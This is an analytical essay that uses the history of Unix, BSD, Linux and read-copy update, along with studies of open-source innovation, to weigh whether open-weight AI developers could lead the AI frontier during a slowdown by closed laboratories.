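# Open-source software history as evidence on whether open AI models can lead the frontier

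## What it means for an open project to lead

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, change and redistribute under its licence. Most of the world's servers and phones run on it, and people who argue about artificial intelligence now treat its history as a precedent, because several AI companies let anyone download their models. Advocates of such models often cite Linux, the free operating system that began as a copy of Unix and later replaced it. Closed AI laboratories keep their models on their own computers and sell access to them. Much of the argument is about whether, if these laboratories slowed down, open developers would advance the frontier (the most capable models that exist at a given date) themselves or stop near the level the closed laboratories had reached.

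A slowdown at the frontier became a real possibility in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September, but nobody has worked out how to do it yet. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed global competition, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles, and noted that the companies' proposals depend on their acting together.

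If open developers can only follow, a pause by the closed laboratories slows everyone. If open developers can lead, they overtake the paused laboratories after some months and keep advancing the frontier with models that anyone can copy and that can't be recalled. In a wide range of cases between these two, open developers keep advancing, but at a fraction of the old speed.

### Open source, open weights, fully open

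The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) sets ten conditions for calling software open source. The licence must let people modify the program and distribute the result, and it may not exclude any group or any kind of use, including business use. The developer must supply the source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. These conditions let people fork a project, which means starting independent development from a copy of its code. If the original developers lose interest, somebody else can continue the work with everything they had except their knowledge of it.

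That guarantee carries over badly to AI because the code that runs a language model is only a small part of it. Most of what matters is in the weights, the numerical parameters that the developer sets by training the model on enormous amounts of text. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually without the training data or the full training code. A current example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI put online on 4 November 2026. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the model was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale.

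Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, consider "open-weight" more accurate than the common label "open source" for most such models, because their developers hold back the training code and data. The licences can also fail to meet the Open Source Definition, which requires that the rights reach everybody without an additional licence. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, pointed out that Moonshot's licence for the earlier Kimi K3 requires companies that run the model as a service to negotiate a separate agreement above a threshold of $20 million.

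A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code, so that others can retrain it. On 30 November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, released Olmicro. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes it as five fully open models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. These small models are for researchers with modest computing budgets. In November 2025, Ai2's *Olmo 3* presented the institute's flagship family, with the means to trace it back to its training data.

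The Open Source Initiative's separate definition for AI takes a disputed position between the two. A developer must release the weights, the complete training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but need not release the data itself. In the explanatory notes to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the organisation reasons that training data is not the same as source code, because practitioners who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from the data. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe the disagreement in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*. Some hold that the data works like source code, since the weights encode its statistical properties, while others answer that privacy, licensing and consent complicate full release.

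Which side is right depends on the goal. The weights are usually enough to adapt an existing model to a new task, but the data and training code matter a great deal for building a better successor from scratch, which a project must do to lead. Even the Open Source Initiative's milder standard, which requires an account of the data, is rarely met. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that included this account. So most of the open models that people compare with Linux lack the property that let programmers continue Linux-like projects without their founders.

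### Four achievements that pass under one word

When somebody writes that an open project "won" or "leads", the claim could be any of these:

- *Origination*: the project was the first to have a technique or a capability.
- *Parity*: it matches the best proprietary product on the qualities that users care about.
- *Adoption*: a large share of users or machines run it.
- *Pace-setting*: it advances the frontier repeatedly after reaching parity, so that proprietary rivals follow.

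Linux matched and displaced the proprietary Unix systems, so it achieved both parity and adoption, but it took its basic design from Unix, which Bell Labs originated. Whether Linux also set the pace is a separate question.

Adoption is the easiest of these to count and probably the least informative about leadership. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, drawing on Mozilla's figures, puts open models at 20% of usage, measured by the volume of text processed, and 4% of revenue. The gap mostly reflects price. People choose a cheap model for work it can do, and their choice doesn't show who invented its methods.

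Whether an open model has reached parity depends on the measure. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, and Bengio and colleagues report that it performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, nevertheless maintain that no one used R1 for economically valuable work. That is hard to take literally, but they draw a useful contrast with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, both open-weight, which by August 2026 they judged capable of many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap also depends on the test, with open models four to six months behind when the questions are public and eight to ten months behind when they are not.

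A short lag behind closed models is weak evidence of how fast open developers would advance if closed laboratories slowed down. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, attributes much of open developers' ability to keep up to constant distillation from the best closed models. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so open developers would lose this source of improvement if closed laboratories stopped releasing stronger models. However, Lambert adds that distillation seems to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and feedback instead of a stronger model's outputs.

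Lambert has built open models for years and counts himself among their biggest advocates, which gives his forecast some weight. He thinks that by far the most likely outcome is that the best open models will keep trailing the best closed ones by six to nine months. He can imagine open developers taking the lead only through a fundamental innovation, such as a way to merge and share separately trained expert models, or a hundredfold fall in the cost of training. His forecast assumes that the closed laboratories keep advancing, so it is only indirect evidence about what would happen if they stopped.

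### Who makes the open product

The word "open" describes the terms on which people can get a product. It doesn't specify who made the product, and it covers at least three quite different arrangements.

People often picture open source as a volunteer community, where people contribute on their own behalf and no single employer directs the work. AI has had a few such projects. The best known is BLOOM, a language model that the BigScience workshop released in July 2022. Lambert describes it as a community-driven, large-scale training run. BLOOM came with weights, data and code, although its licence restricted some uses.

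A group of firms can also share code. Each pays its own engineers to improve a common base that none of them sells by itself, and they compete on what they build on top. This arrangement is common in software but has almost no counterpart among large AI models. Chinese laboratories come closest. According to Lambert, many of them build on their peers' published innovations, though each still trains its own models. In Switzerland, a consortium of public bodies, not competing companies, trained a national model on public supercomputers and, as Mozilla notes, released the weights, data and training code. Lambert expects a commercial version to arrive eventually, and Play Podcasts lists an essay of his titled *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*.

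A firm can also build a product alone and release the result, as Moonshot did with Kimi, DeepSeek with R1, and Meta with its Llama models. Outsiders may adapt the product, but they cannot make the next one unless they have comparable resources. The supply therefore lasts only as long as the firm has a reason to continue. People often give a commercial reason, which is that a company may gain by giving AI models away if it sells complements, products that sell more when the models become cheaper. Lambert is sceptical that this goes far, and writes in *Interconnects* that very few businesses have a real monetary reason to build open models. Smith and colleagues worry instead that large firms can open selected parts of their technology to entrench their own position while profiting from other people's contributions.

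The success of a volunteer project is evidence that volunteers can coordinate difficult work, but it is poor evidence that a company will keep paying for training runs and then give away the results. If a well-funded company surpassed the closed laboratories and published its model's weights, the frontier would be open in the sense that anyone could download the model, but the achievement would be due more to the company's budget than to anything in the history of collaborative programming.

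### How much a precedent can prove

Both sides of the argument use software history as evidence, and there is a standard rule for how far evidence should move a belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | alternative)

The prior odds are how much more likely one thinks the hypothesis is than its alternative before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The fraction is the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the alternative is true. If the two probabilities are equal, even vivid evidence leaves the odds unchanged.

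Suppose, purely for illustration, that a history in which open software projects mostly followed proprietary ones has a probability of 0.8 if open AI developers cannot lead and 0.6 if they can. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.33. Someone who began at even odds that open developers cannot lead should therefore move to odds of 4 to 3, a small but real increase in probability from 50% to about 57%.

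The most important number in the example is 0.6, the probability of a history of following if open AI developers can lead. It is that high because software projects may have followed for reasons with no bearing on AI. Programmers who wanted a free replacement for a product they already used had to copy it, however capable they were. The same rule limits what advocates can infer from Linux. Writing an operating system takes mainly skilled people's time, whereas pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model, takes a great deal of money. Linux could therefore have succeeded whether or not open AI developers can lead, and to that extent its success favours neither view.

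Ten independent precedents that each raised the odds by a third would together raise them by a factor of about 18, enough to convince most people. Independence here means that once the hypothesis is fixed, knowing one case doesn't help predict the next. But open-source projects shared licences, tools, contributors and often the motive of replacing an expensive product, so after the first few, another case of the same type adds little. A case that differs in a relevant respect, such as one where the proprietary leader stalled, can add more evidence than several that repeat the pattern.

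The precedents that come to mind are also a biased sample. People remember Linux because it succeeded, and have mostly never heard of the projects that programmers abandoned. This is selection bias, because whether a case gets noticed depends on the outcome being studied. If 1,000 ambitious open projects each had a 1% chance of ever leading their field, the chance that at least one succeeded would be above 99.99%. If each had a 0.5% chance, it would still be about 99.3%. Knowing only that a famous success exists therefore barely helps distinguish the two cases, even though open projects are twice as likely to lead in the first. Telling them apart requires counting the failures as well as the successes.

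The same filter already applies to open AI models, and Lambert observes that only the most successful ones get adopted at all. It may also bias the record against open projects that create something new in a field with no commercial product. People notice a free replacement for a famous product because they already know the original, while these projects may go unnoticed for years.

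## From Unix to Linux, 1969 to 2017

Linux, the free replacement that people remember best, replaced Unix. Both are operating systems, which divide a computer's processors, memory and disks among the programs running on it. Ken Thompson, Dennis Ritchie and a few colleagues started Unix in 1969 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. The two systems make a good test case because the record is fairly clear about who originated the design, who caught up and who took it further.

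### A telephone company's operating system

Thompson and Ritchie had been working on Multics, an ambitious system for sharing one large computer among many users, which Bell Labs was abandoning. They spent 1969 asking for a machine on which to write an alternative, but management never agreed. Ritchie (1980), in *The Evolution of the Unix Time-sharing System*, admitted that the group had wanted a lot of money for a few people with a vague plan. Thompson instead found a little-used small computer, a PDP-7, and built the file system that he and his colleagues had sketched on blackboards. The work took very little code. Fork, which lets a running program create a copy of itself, took 27 lines. Some of the ideas were also borrowed. Unix separates fork from the loading of a new program, as did an earlier Berkeley system that Thompson knew.

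A corporate laboratory created Unix, but it did so with few people, some borrowed ideas and a spare computer. This is one reason outsiders could later repeat the work.

A 1956 antitrust settlement barred AT&T from every business except communications, so it could not sell Unix, which its researchers had developed. Instead, according to Spinellis in *A Repository of Unix History and Evolution*, it licensed the system without royalties through simple letter agreements. Kelkar (2026), in an essay on what open-weight AI developers could learn from open-source software, says universities paid between $150 and $800. The licence included the source code, which lecturers used in their teaching. In 1977 John Lions, at the University of New South Wales, printed all 9,073 lines of the kernel (the core of the system, which controls the hardware) with about as much commentary. The booklet went off sale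 within a year, but Spinellis notes that photocopies of photocopies circulated for two decades.

A university could read and change Unix but could share its changes only with others who held an AT&T licence, so Unix wasn't open source in the modern sense. The terms also tightened. A new antitrust settlement broke up the Bell System on 1 January 1984 and freed AT&T to sell software. *OSI Position Paper on the SCO-vs.-IBM Complaint* (Raymond and Landley, 2003) dates AT&T's development of Unix as a commercial product from that year. By then thousands of programmers had learned how Unix worked by reading its source code.

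### Berkeley takes over the research

The University of California at Berkeley received its first Unix tape in January 1974. McKusick (1999), one of the developers, recounts this history in *Twenty Years of Berkeley Unix*. In 1977 a graduate student, Bill Joy, began mailing out tapes of Berkeley's additions, called the Berkeley Software Distribution (BSD). Bell Labs then released a version of Unix without virtual memory, which lets a program use more memory than the machine physically has. Berkeley had added it by the end of 1979.

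That version was also the last from the Bell Labs researchers. A different group at AT&T took over and concentrated on stable commercial releases, so nobody collected and distributed the improvements universities were making until Berkeley began doing so. In 1980 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began paying Berkeley to develop Unix as a common system for DARPA's contractors.

The next release, 4.2BSD, came out in August 1983. It had a much faster file system than AT&T's System V and built-in support for TCP/IP, the protocols on which the internet runs, which System V lacked. Berkeley issued more than 1,000 site licences in eighteen months, and most companies selling Unix computers shipped 4.2BSD instead of System V. Here a project that shared its source code led and proprietary rivals followed, but within a few years AT&T had added networking and other Berkeley improvements to System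 V, and most of the vendors switched back.

Berkeley's lead supports the advocates of open development only in part. Until 1989 everyone who received BSD needed an AT&T source licence first, so the code was shared only among licensees. The developers were a small salaried group with a government contract, and they started from Bell Labs' code. Even the networking software began as a prototype from a contractor, Bolt, Beranek and Newman. But the episode shows that outsiders with the source code and steady funding could advance a system after its originators had turned to selling it.

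### Work that strangers could divide

In 1983 Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT who objected to proprietary restrictions on software, launched the GNU ("GNU's Not Unix") project to write a complete free replacement for Unix. By the end of the decade GNU had produced many of the tools programmers needed, including debuggers and the GCC compiler, but no working kernel. *Free For All*, a history of free software, describes how Stallman's attitude spread to Berkeley, where programmers had seen their code go into AT&T's Unix while AT&T acted as its sole owner.

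AT&T's rising licence fees gave Berkeley a practical reason as well. Companies that wanted only the networking code asked for it separately, and in June 1989 Berkeley released it on terms that let anyone redistribute it. Keith Bostic, one of its developers, then proposed releasing the rest of the system the same way. McKusick and a colleague thought this was hopeless, but agreed to handle the kernel if Bostic could replace the hundreds of utilities, small programs that do things like list files and sort text. Bostic asked for volunteers over the internet and at conferences to rewrite the utilities using only their published descriptions. He offered them only a place in the list of contributors. Within eighteen months they had replaced nearly all the important ones.

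The work went fast because Bell Labs had already decided what to build, which is the hardest thing for strangers to agree on. A typical Unix utility reads a stream of text and writes another, and its manual page specifies its options and output. A volunteer could therefore write a new sorting program without knowing who was writing the search program, or how. Volunteers could test a new program by running it and the old one on the same input and comparing the results.

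The kernel has a similar boundary on its outside. Programs request its services through a fixed set of system calls, such as "open this file" or "read from it". Any new kernel that responded to those calls in the same way could run existing Unix programs, including everything GNU had written. The parts inside the boundary depend on one another much more, and three people at Berkeley took on the work of replacing them. They went through the system file by file over several months, removing Bell Labs code, until only six kernel files remained that they couldn't easily rewrite. Berkeley released the rest in June 1991. Bill Jolitz replaced the six files within half a year and put a complete free Unix for PCs on the internet.

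Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, began writing his own kernel in 1991 on a PC running Minix, a small imitation of Unix. Andrew Tanenbaum had written Minix for teaching after he could no longer use Unix freely, according to IRCNow's *Fifty Years of Freedom*. Linux contained no Bell Labs code, but it followed the Unix design closely enough to run GNU's tools. McKusick estimated in 1999 that about half of the utilities packaged with Linux came from BSD. People who credit Linux with replacing Unix usually mean this whole collection of software, which had lacked only a kernel before Torvalds wrote his.

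Jolitz's free BSD might well have filled the same role, but AT&T's Unix subsidiary sued the university and BSDI, a company that had begun selling a BSD system in January 1992. A judge refused to halt distribution, and the January 1994 settlement removed three of 18,000 files. Salus (2015), in *Dueling UNIXes and the UNIX Wars*, concludes that the case slowed the free versions of BSD for nearly two years and that Linux gained support as a result. If so, it was partly luck that Linux in particular succeeded, but some free Unix for the PC was coming anyway.

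Linux then attracted far more contributors than Unix had. Spinellis traced one line of Unix from Bell Labs in 1972 through Berkeley to FreeBSD, a descendant of Jolitz's system, in 2016 and found 973 contributors, 29 of whom had worked at Bell Labs. The comparable record for the Linux kernel listed 18,465 authors. Early Unix contributors are harder to identify, so the true ratio is probably smaller than 19 to 1, but only a very large undercount would close the gap.

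A known design stops helping developers when they reach the frontier, a weakness that an internal Microsoft memo pointed out in 1998. Once Linux could do what Unix did, its developers had no existing design to follow for new features.

### The supercomputer count

Linux's takeover from Unix is easiest to follow in the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's 500 fastest computers that researchers have compiled since 1993.

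| List | Machines running Linux | Machines running Unix |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1 | 497 |
| 2003 | 184 | 289 |
| November 2007 | 426 | 30 |
| November 2008 | 439 | 23 |
| November 2017 | 500 | 0 |

The figures for 1998, 2003 and 2008 come from an article by Paul Rubens in Datamation. Its 2008 figures for Linux and Unix both exclude 31 machines that ran a mixture of the two. Linux Magazine's *Top 500* gives the figures for 2007, when Linux ran on 85% of the list. The Linux Foundation's *Linux Runs All of the World's Fastest Supercomputers* (2017) reports that Linux had reached 100%. According to *Linux Totally Dominates Supercomputers* (2017), the last two machines on the list without Linux were Chinese and ran AIX, IBM's version of Unix.

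These numbers measure adoption among a small and unusual group of buyers. The list ranks machines by their speed at solving a large system of linear equations, and each machine counts once. It does not show who wrote the operating system or who had its ideas first. Linux's supporters have often drawn broader conclusions from its share of the list. When that share was 89%, the Open Source Initiative's *Linux leads in Top500 supercomputers, again and even moreso* took it as confirmation that open source is "a superior basis for innovation". By that reasoning, the 2017 list would be even stronger evidence for proprietary chip design, since TOP500's *Highlights* (2017) put Intel processors in 471 of the 500 machines.

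The Linux Foundation went further in 2013 and called Linux the single driving force behind the disproportionate growth of supercomputing capacity over the previous decade, although it granted that chips were primarily responsible for the rise in speed. Later figures also suggest that chips played a large part. Between November 2007 and November 2017, the combined speed of the 500 machines rose about 121-fold, from 6.97 to 845 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second), while Linux's share of the list rose from 85% to 100%. Linux may well have made it easier to try unusual designs, but its growing share can't account for an increase of that size.

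### Read-copy update

Read-copy update (RCU) is a good candidate for testing whether Linux developers went beyond the techniques of proprietary Unix, because its origins are well documented. RCU lets many processors read shared data at full speed while another processor changes it.

A kernel holds a lot of data that processors read constantly but rarely change, such as the routing table for network traffic. If one processor deletes an entry and frees its memory while another is still reading it, the second can read whatever that memory now holds, and the system may crash. Kernels traditionally prevent this with a lock or a counter of current readers. Both require every reader to write to a shared memory location before reading, so the processors must pass that location back and forth between their caches. On a large machine, this can take far longer than the reading itself.

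With RCU, readers write nothing that other processors need to see. Take a list in which entry A points to B and B points to C, and suppose that a processor wants to delete B:

1. It takes a lock that excludes other updaters, but not readers, and changes A to point directly to C.
2. It releases the lock and leaves B in memory. New readers now go from A to C. A reader that had already reached B can still follow B's pointer to C.
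3. It waits until every read that was under way at the moment of the change has finished. This wait is the "grace period".
4. It frees B's memory.

To change an entry instead of deleting it, the updater copies it, changes the copy and switches the pointer to the copy, which explains the name.

Step 3 is clever because readers never report that they have finished. RCU relies on tasks not giving up their processor in the middle of a read, so when a processor switches tasks, any read it was running must be over. Once every processor has switched at least once, the grace period has ended. *Read-Copy Update*, by McKenney, Appavoo and colleagues, describes the simplest way to ensure that they all switch. The updater runs briefly on each processor in turn, which proves that the earlier task there has stopped.

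With read-copy-update (RCU), readers may see slightly out-of-date data, updaters have to wait, and deleted entries occupy memory for longer. The method usually improves performance when updates make up a much smaller share of accesses than one divided by the number of processors, so well under 12.5% on a machine with eight. The gain can then be very large. McKenney, Boyd-Wickizer and Walpole, in *RCU Usage In the Linux Kernel*, timed an empty RCU read against raising and lowering a shared counter. On one processor, the read took 6 nanoseconds and the counter took 66. With sixteen processors, the read still took 6 nanoseconds, but the counter took 2,819.

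Linux developers didn't invent read-copy update (RCU). *Read the Fscking Papers!*, a bibliography that accompanies the kernel's documentation, lists several mechanisms that came close to it from 1980 onwards, including one in a mainframe system in 1986. In 1993 the computer maker Sequent added RCU in its modern form to DYNIX/ptx, its proprietary Unix. RCU was first published in an August 1995 patent in the names of two Sequent engineers, John Slingwine and Paul McKenney. In 2000 two Linux programmers, Rusty Russell and Phil Rumpf, sketched much the same idea in an email exchange that, according to the bibliography, would probably have led to another independent invention. McKenney and others presented RCU to Linux developers in 2001, and it entered the kernel in October 2002.

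The open product therefore came about nine years after the proprietary one. That gap overstates how far behind the Linux programmers were in ability, because for part of that time they had no use for RCU. The first Linux kernel to support several processors, in 1996, let only one of them execute kernel code at a time, so there was little simultaneous reading for RCU to speed up.

After 2002, Linux began to change RCU in turn. The theme of McKenney's 2008 history of RCU was that Linux had changed it more than the reverse. Linux developers adapted RCU to real-time systems in 2005, so that urgent tasks could interrupt a read, and in 2006 they produced a variant that allowed readers to pause. A hierarchical version followed in 2008. In 2011 the kernel gained a way to look up file names without taking any locks. Uses of RCU in the kernel code grew from none in 2002 to more than 6,500 in 2013,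 and McKenney, Boyd-Wickizer and Walpole knew of no other widely used kernel that applied it in so many ways.

In this comparison, a proprietary company originated RCU and an open project led afterwards, but the same engineer, McKenney, was central to both. After IBM bought Sequent in 1999, he continued working on RCU as an IBM employee. IBM also held the patents and, as the bibliography notes, allowed the technique only in software under the GNU project's licences, which kept it out of proprietary rivals.

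### IBM and the bicycle

IBM moved its DB2 database to Linux in 1998, began supporting work on the kernel in 2000, and announced in December 2000 that it would spend $1 billion on Linux the following year. Its Linux Technology Center employed kernel engineers in Oregon, and IBM had others in India.

In March 2003, SCO sued IBM for at least $1 billion. SCO had begun as Caldera, which sold Linux, and had bought the old AT&T Unix business in 2001. Its complaint described Linux before IBM's involvement as "the software equivalent of a bicycle" and Unix as a luxury car. SCO argued that hobbyists with single-processor computers could not have made Linux fit for large companies without coordination, expensive test equipment, Unix code, Unix expertise and a lot of money. It concluded that IBM must have supplied these, including SCO's secrets.

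In *A look at the SCO complaint*, published on the Linux news site LWN, Corbet (2003) replied that textbooks had described Unix methods for decades and that SCO had not identified a single copied line. He called IBM's investment massive but a small part of the resources that had gone into free operating systems. Raymond and Landley, writing for the Open Source Initiative, noted that Linux ran on 64-bit processors in 1994, five years before IBM became involved. In 1996 it supported machines with several processors, when SCO's own UnixWare was still unstable on them. Alan Cox had led that work from 1995 on a two-processor machine that Caldera supplied.

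This refutes the claim that Linux was a toy before IBM arrived, but it doesn't quite show that Linux was already a high-end system. Raymond and Landley treat the step from one processor to two as the great barrier and later steps as far less challenging. Yet programs that used the 1996 kernel heavily ran poorly even on two processors, and removing that bottleneck took years of work, much of it by corporate engineers. Raymond and Landley's own standard for a high-end system was Sun's proprietary Solaris, which they acknowledged was still the dominant Unix among large companies in mid-2003. Linux before IBM wasn't a purely amateur product either, since a company had paid for the hardware.

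SCO dropped most of the bicycle language within months. *The amended SCO complaint* (2003) reported that the new version claimed RCU, although AT&T's System V had never contained it. SCO filed for bankruptcy in 2007, and in 2010 a jury found that Novell, an earlier owner of the Unix business, had never sold SCO the Unix copyrights. In 2021 IBM paid SCO's bankruptcy estate $14.25 million to settle the remaining claims. No court ruled on how far Linux would have developed without IBM.

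### Why Linux displaced Unix

Price mattered a great deal. BSDI sold its system with source code for $995 and advertised this as 99% off, which implies that the AT&T equivalent cost around $100,000. *Linux Foundation Maps Top500 Run* (Hemsoth, 2013) points to vendors' practice of charging for every node, meaning each of the separate computers that make up a supercomputer. A laboratory that supported its own Linux paid no such fee. It could also alter the system to suit unusual hardware without asking anyone. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told Communications of the ACM that users could apply improvements at once instead of waiting for a central development team.

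These advantages grew with cheap PC hardware. In June 2007, 373 of the 500 machines on the TOP500 list were clusters, which link many fairly ordinary computers over a fast network (TOP500, *Highlights*, June 2007). By November, 354 of the 500 used Intel processors (TOP500, *Highlights*, November 2007). Each node of a cluster runs its own copy of the operating system, so Linux could take over supercomputing while each copy managed only a few processors, long before it matched Solaris on a single large machine.

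Windows is a useful check on this explanation. It ran on the same cheap processors, came from one rich company with thousands of engineers, and had no competing versions, yet it ran only six of the 500 machines in November 2007. Unlike Linux, it wasn't free, its source code wasn't open, and it wasn't compatible with the Unix programs that scientists already had. FreeBSD had all three advantages and still lost to Linux, so they explain fairly well why some free Unix won, but not why it was Linux.

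Rivalry among the Unix vendors helped Linux. Salus names dozens of companies that sold their own Unix variants in the 1980s. When AT&T allied with Sun, its rivals formed the Open Software Foundation in 1988 to write a Unix of their own, and AT&T's side set up a competing organisation. Each recruited about 200 members, but by the mid-1990s both had faded or merged away. Meanwhile, every vendor was paying to develop much the same system. Linux gave them a common base that no competitor controlled. That probably attracted IBM as much as any enthusiasm for open source did.

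Corporate engineers contributed less to Linux's early takeover from Unix than SCO supposed. When the first stable kernel with read-copy-update (RCU) came out in December 2003, Linux already ran on more than a third of the TOP500 supercomputers. The engineers' work mattered more afterwards, on machines with many processors and in advances beyond what Unix had offered.

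## The dispute over whether open source only follows, 1998 to the present

In August 1998 Vinod Valloppillil, a Microsoft employee, wrote a confidential memo about the threat from open-source software. He thought Linux had matched commercial Unix in many respects but doubted that its developers could easily go further. Somebody passed the memo to Eric Raymond, a programmer and leading advocate of open source, who published it online at the end of October as *Halloween Document I* (1998), with his replies between the paragraphs. Microsoft acknowledged that the memo was authentic but described it as an engineering study that did not set policy.

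### Chasing tail lights

Valloppillil first argued that Linux programmers, like Berkeley's volunteers, benefited from having a known design. "Recreate Unix" is a much easier goal to share than "make a good operating system". Linux programmers had years of experience with Unix and already knew which parts worked. They didn't argue about the commands for a text editor, because everyone used the same editor. He compared this to "chasing tail lights", because a known target gives a large, loosely organised group the direction that a strong leader would otherwise have to provide. Once the group catches up, he argued, it loses that direction, and the management needed to reach new frontiers "becomes massive".

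He also predicted, more narrowly, that open projects would find it especially hard to change their core architecture, because such changes make everybody's experience with the old design less valuable. He supported this by quoting an earlier essay, *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, in which Raymond conceded that a scattered community would find it very hard to originate a project, since contributors need something that already runs.

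Raymond's printed reply to the tail-lights argument began with "Nonsense". He wrote that open source needs only one person with a good idea, which others try and which survives if they like it. He regarded massive management as one of the worst obstacles to innovation and thought Linux had already overcome the problem Valloppillil described. As evidence, he cited the programming language Python, the Beowulf method of building supercomputers from cheap PCs, the Squeak programming environment, and Linux's support for several processors.

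The last example is weak because commercial Unix already supported several processors. The other three began with salaried people at a Dutch research institute, NASA and Apple. These three support Raymond's claim that one person or a small team can start something new, but they are poor evidence for his claim that open source succeeded because of the "creative anarchy" of volunteers.

The two men's expectations differ enough to test. If Valloppillil was right, Linux after 1998 should mostly have gained features others had already invented, and deep changes to the kernel should have come slowly or under heavy central direction. If Raymond was right, individuals and small groups should have produced new capabilities that proprietary rivals then copied. But companies soon hired many Linux developers, which complicates the test. A company can give developers both a target and a manager, so Linux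 could have moved ahead even if Valloppillil was right about volunteers.

### Pike's complaint and Cantrill's answer

Rob Pike made a similar charge from Bell Labs, where Unix began and where he had helped write a later operating system, Plan 9. In *Systems Software Research is Irrelevant*, Pike (2000) called Linux "just another copy of the same old stuff". He compared a high-end workstation of 1990 with one of 2000. The processor had gone from 33 to 600 MHz and the memory from 32 to 512 megabytes, but the software was still Unix, the X window system, the Emacs editor and TCP/IP, with a web browser added. But he conceded that "Linux's cleverness is not in the software, but in the development model".

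Pike thought most of the innovation was happening at Microsoft. He expected the objection that Microsoft copied too, and answered that Windows was an industrial response to the Macintosh, which he considered interesting but technically flawed. By that standard, a good reworking of someone else's design counts as innovation, and it is hard to see why the same standard shouldn't apply to Linux.

His explanations also apply beyond open source. A new operating system had to comply with many existing standards, and he estimated that doing so accounted, directly or indirectly, for 90–95% of the work on Plan 9. Writing a realistic system had also come to take many person-years, more than most university departments could supply. If these pressures held back everyone, including Bell Labs, then Linux's reliance on old ideas is weak evidence about open development in particular.

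Bryan Cantrill, an engineer at Sun who worked on Solaris, answered Pike in July 2004 with *Whither systems research?*. He agreed with most of Pike's conclusions, but not that only a new language or operating system counts. He thought a new file system, debugger or way of virtualising a machine could be just as exciting, though still too large a project for even a laboratory full of graduate students to finish in a reasonable time. Sun was working on one of each, and Cantrill had co-written the debugger, so he was partly defending his own work. Still, his list is a fairer test for Linux than Pike's, because a mature operating system advances mainly through its parts.

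### Counting new ideas

Klincewicz (2005), in *Innovativeness of open source software projects*, tried to count innovative projects instead of relying on anecdotes. He classified the 500 most active projects on SourceForge, then the largest site for hosting open-source projects, by whether their technology and their market were new. Benkeltoum (2025) explains in *The Evaluation of Open Source Software Innovativeness* that a project counted as novel only if no comparable function existed before its launch.

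| Category | What was new | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Radical invention | Both the technology and the market | 5 (1%) |
| Technology change | The technology, in an existing market | 4 (0.8%) |
| Platform modification | The operating system it ran on | 52 (10.4%) |
| Marketing innovation | The market, for existing technology | 3 (0.6%) |
| No innovation | None of these | 436 (87.2%) |

(Benkeltoum gives 10.6% for platform modifications, which would bring the total to more than 100%.)

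Critics of open source, such as Webster (2007) in *Open Source is Not Innovative*, cited the five radical inventions in the top row as evidence that the open-source model almost never produces breakthroughs. But Klincewicz's coding depended on how developers described their projects. A forum commenter, cubrewer (2007), wrote in *More about Klincewicz's research* that Klincewicz counted any project as non-innovative if its description contained a phrase such as "similar to". If so, he would have put a project with a real improvement in the bottom row if its developer introduced the improvement by comparing it with a familiar product.

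For the argument about parity, the bigger limitation is that he classified whole projects. Under these rules Linux is one copy of Unix, whatever its developers added later, including their work on read-copy update. The count therefore measures how often open projects originate a new kind of product, not whether they lead after catching up, which is what Valloppillil and Raymond disagreed about.

Klincewicz also found that the innovative projects attracted high interest from developers and users. This is some evidence against the view that volunteers gather only around a known target, but it is weak because there were so few such projects. The software developer Martin Fowler had a more favourable impression the same year. His *Open Source Research* (2005) credited open-source developers with much of the interesting new work in Java software for large organisations, and listed tools such as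 Hibernate, JUnit and Spring. Programmers used these tools themselves, so they could see what was missing without a product to copy.

### Would proprietary software look more inventive?

The 87% figure for open projects means little without the same figure for proprietary ones. Much commercial software does accounting, stock control or payroll in a well-established way, and most of it would presumably fall in the bottom row of Klincewicz's grid too.

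*Assessing Innovation in the Software Sector* (Lorenzi and Rossi, 2008) made the most direct comparison. Three experts scored 134 programs from small Italian firms, 107 proprietary and 27 open, from 1 to 5 on five kinds of novelty. For technological newness to the market, the three experts' scores added up to a median of 11 for the open programs and 7 for the proprietary ones. The open programs also scored significantly higher on three of the other four measures. The main test showed no significant difference between the two groups on the last measure, original modules.

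This result probably makes open source look more innovative than it was. Lorenzi and Rossi chose the experts partly because they were nearby and affordable, and the experts could discover each program's licence from its website. Benkeltoum adds that many of the "open" products were hybrids that firms had built on open components. He also questions the high scores, because the experts judged more than a third of the products new to the market, while earlier research put radical innovations at about 10% of new products. The programs also came from small Italian firms far from the frontier of computing, and nearly half were management systems.

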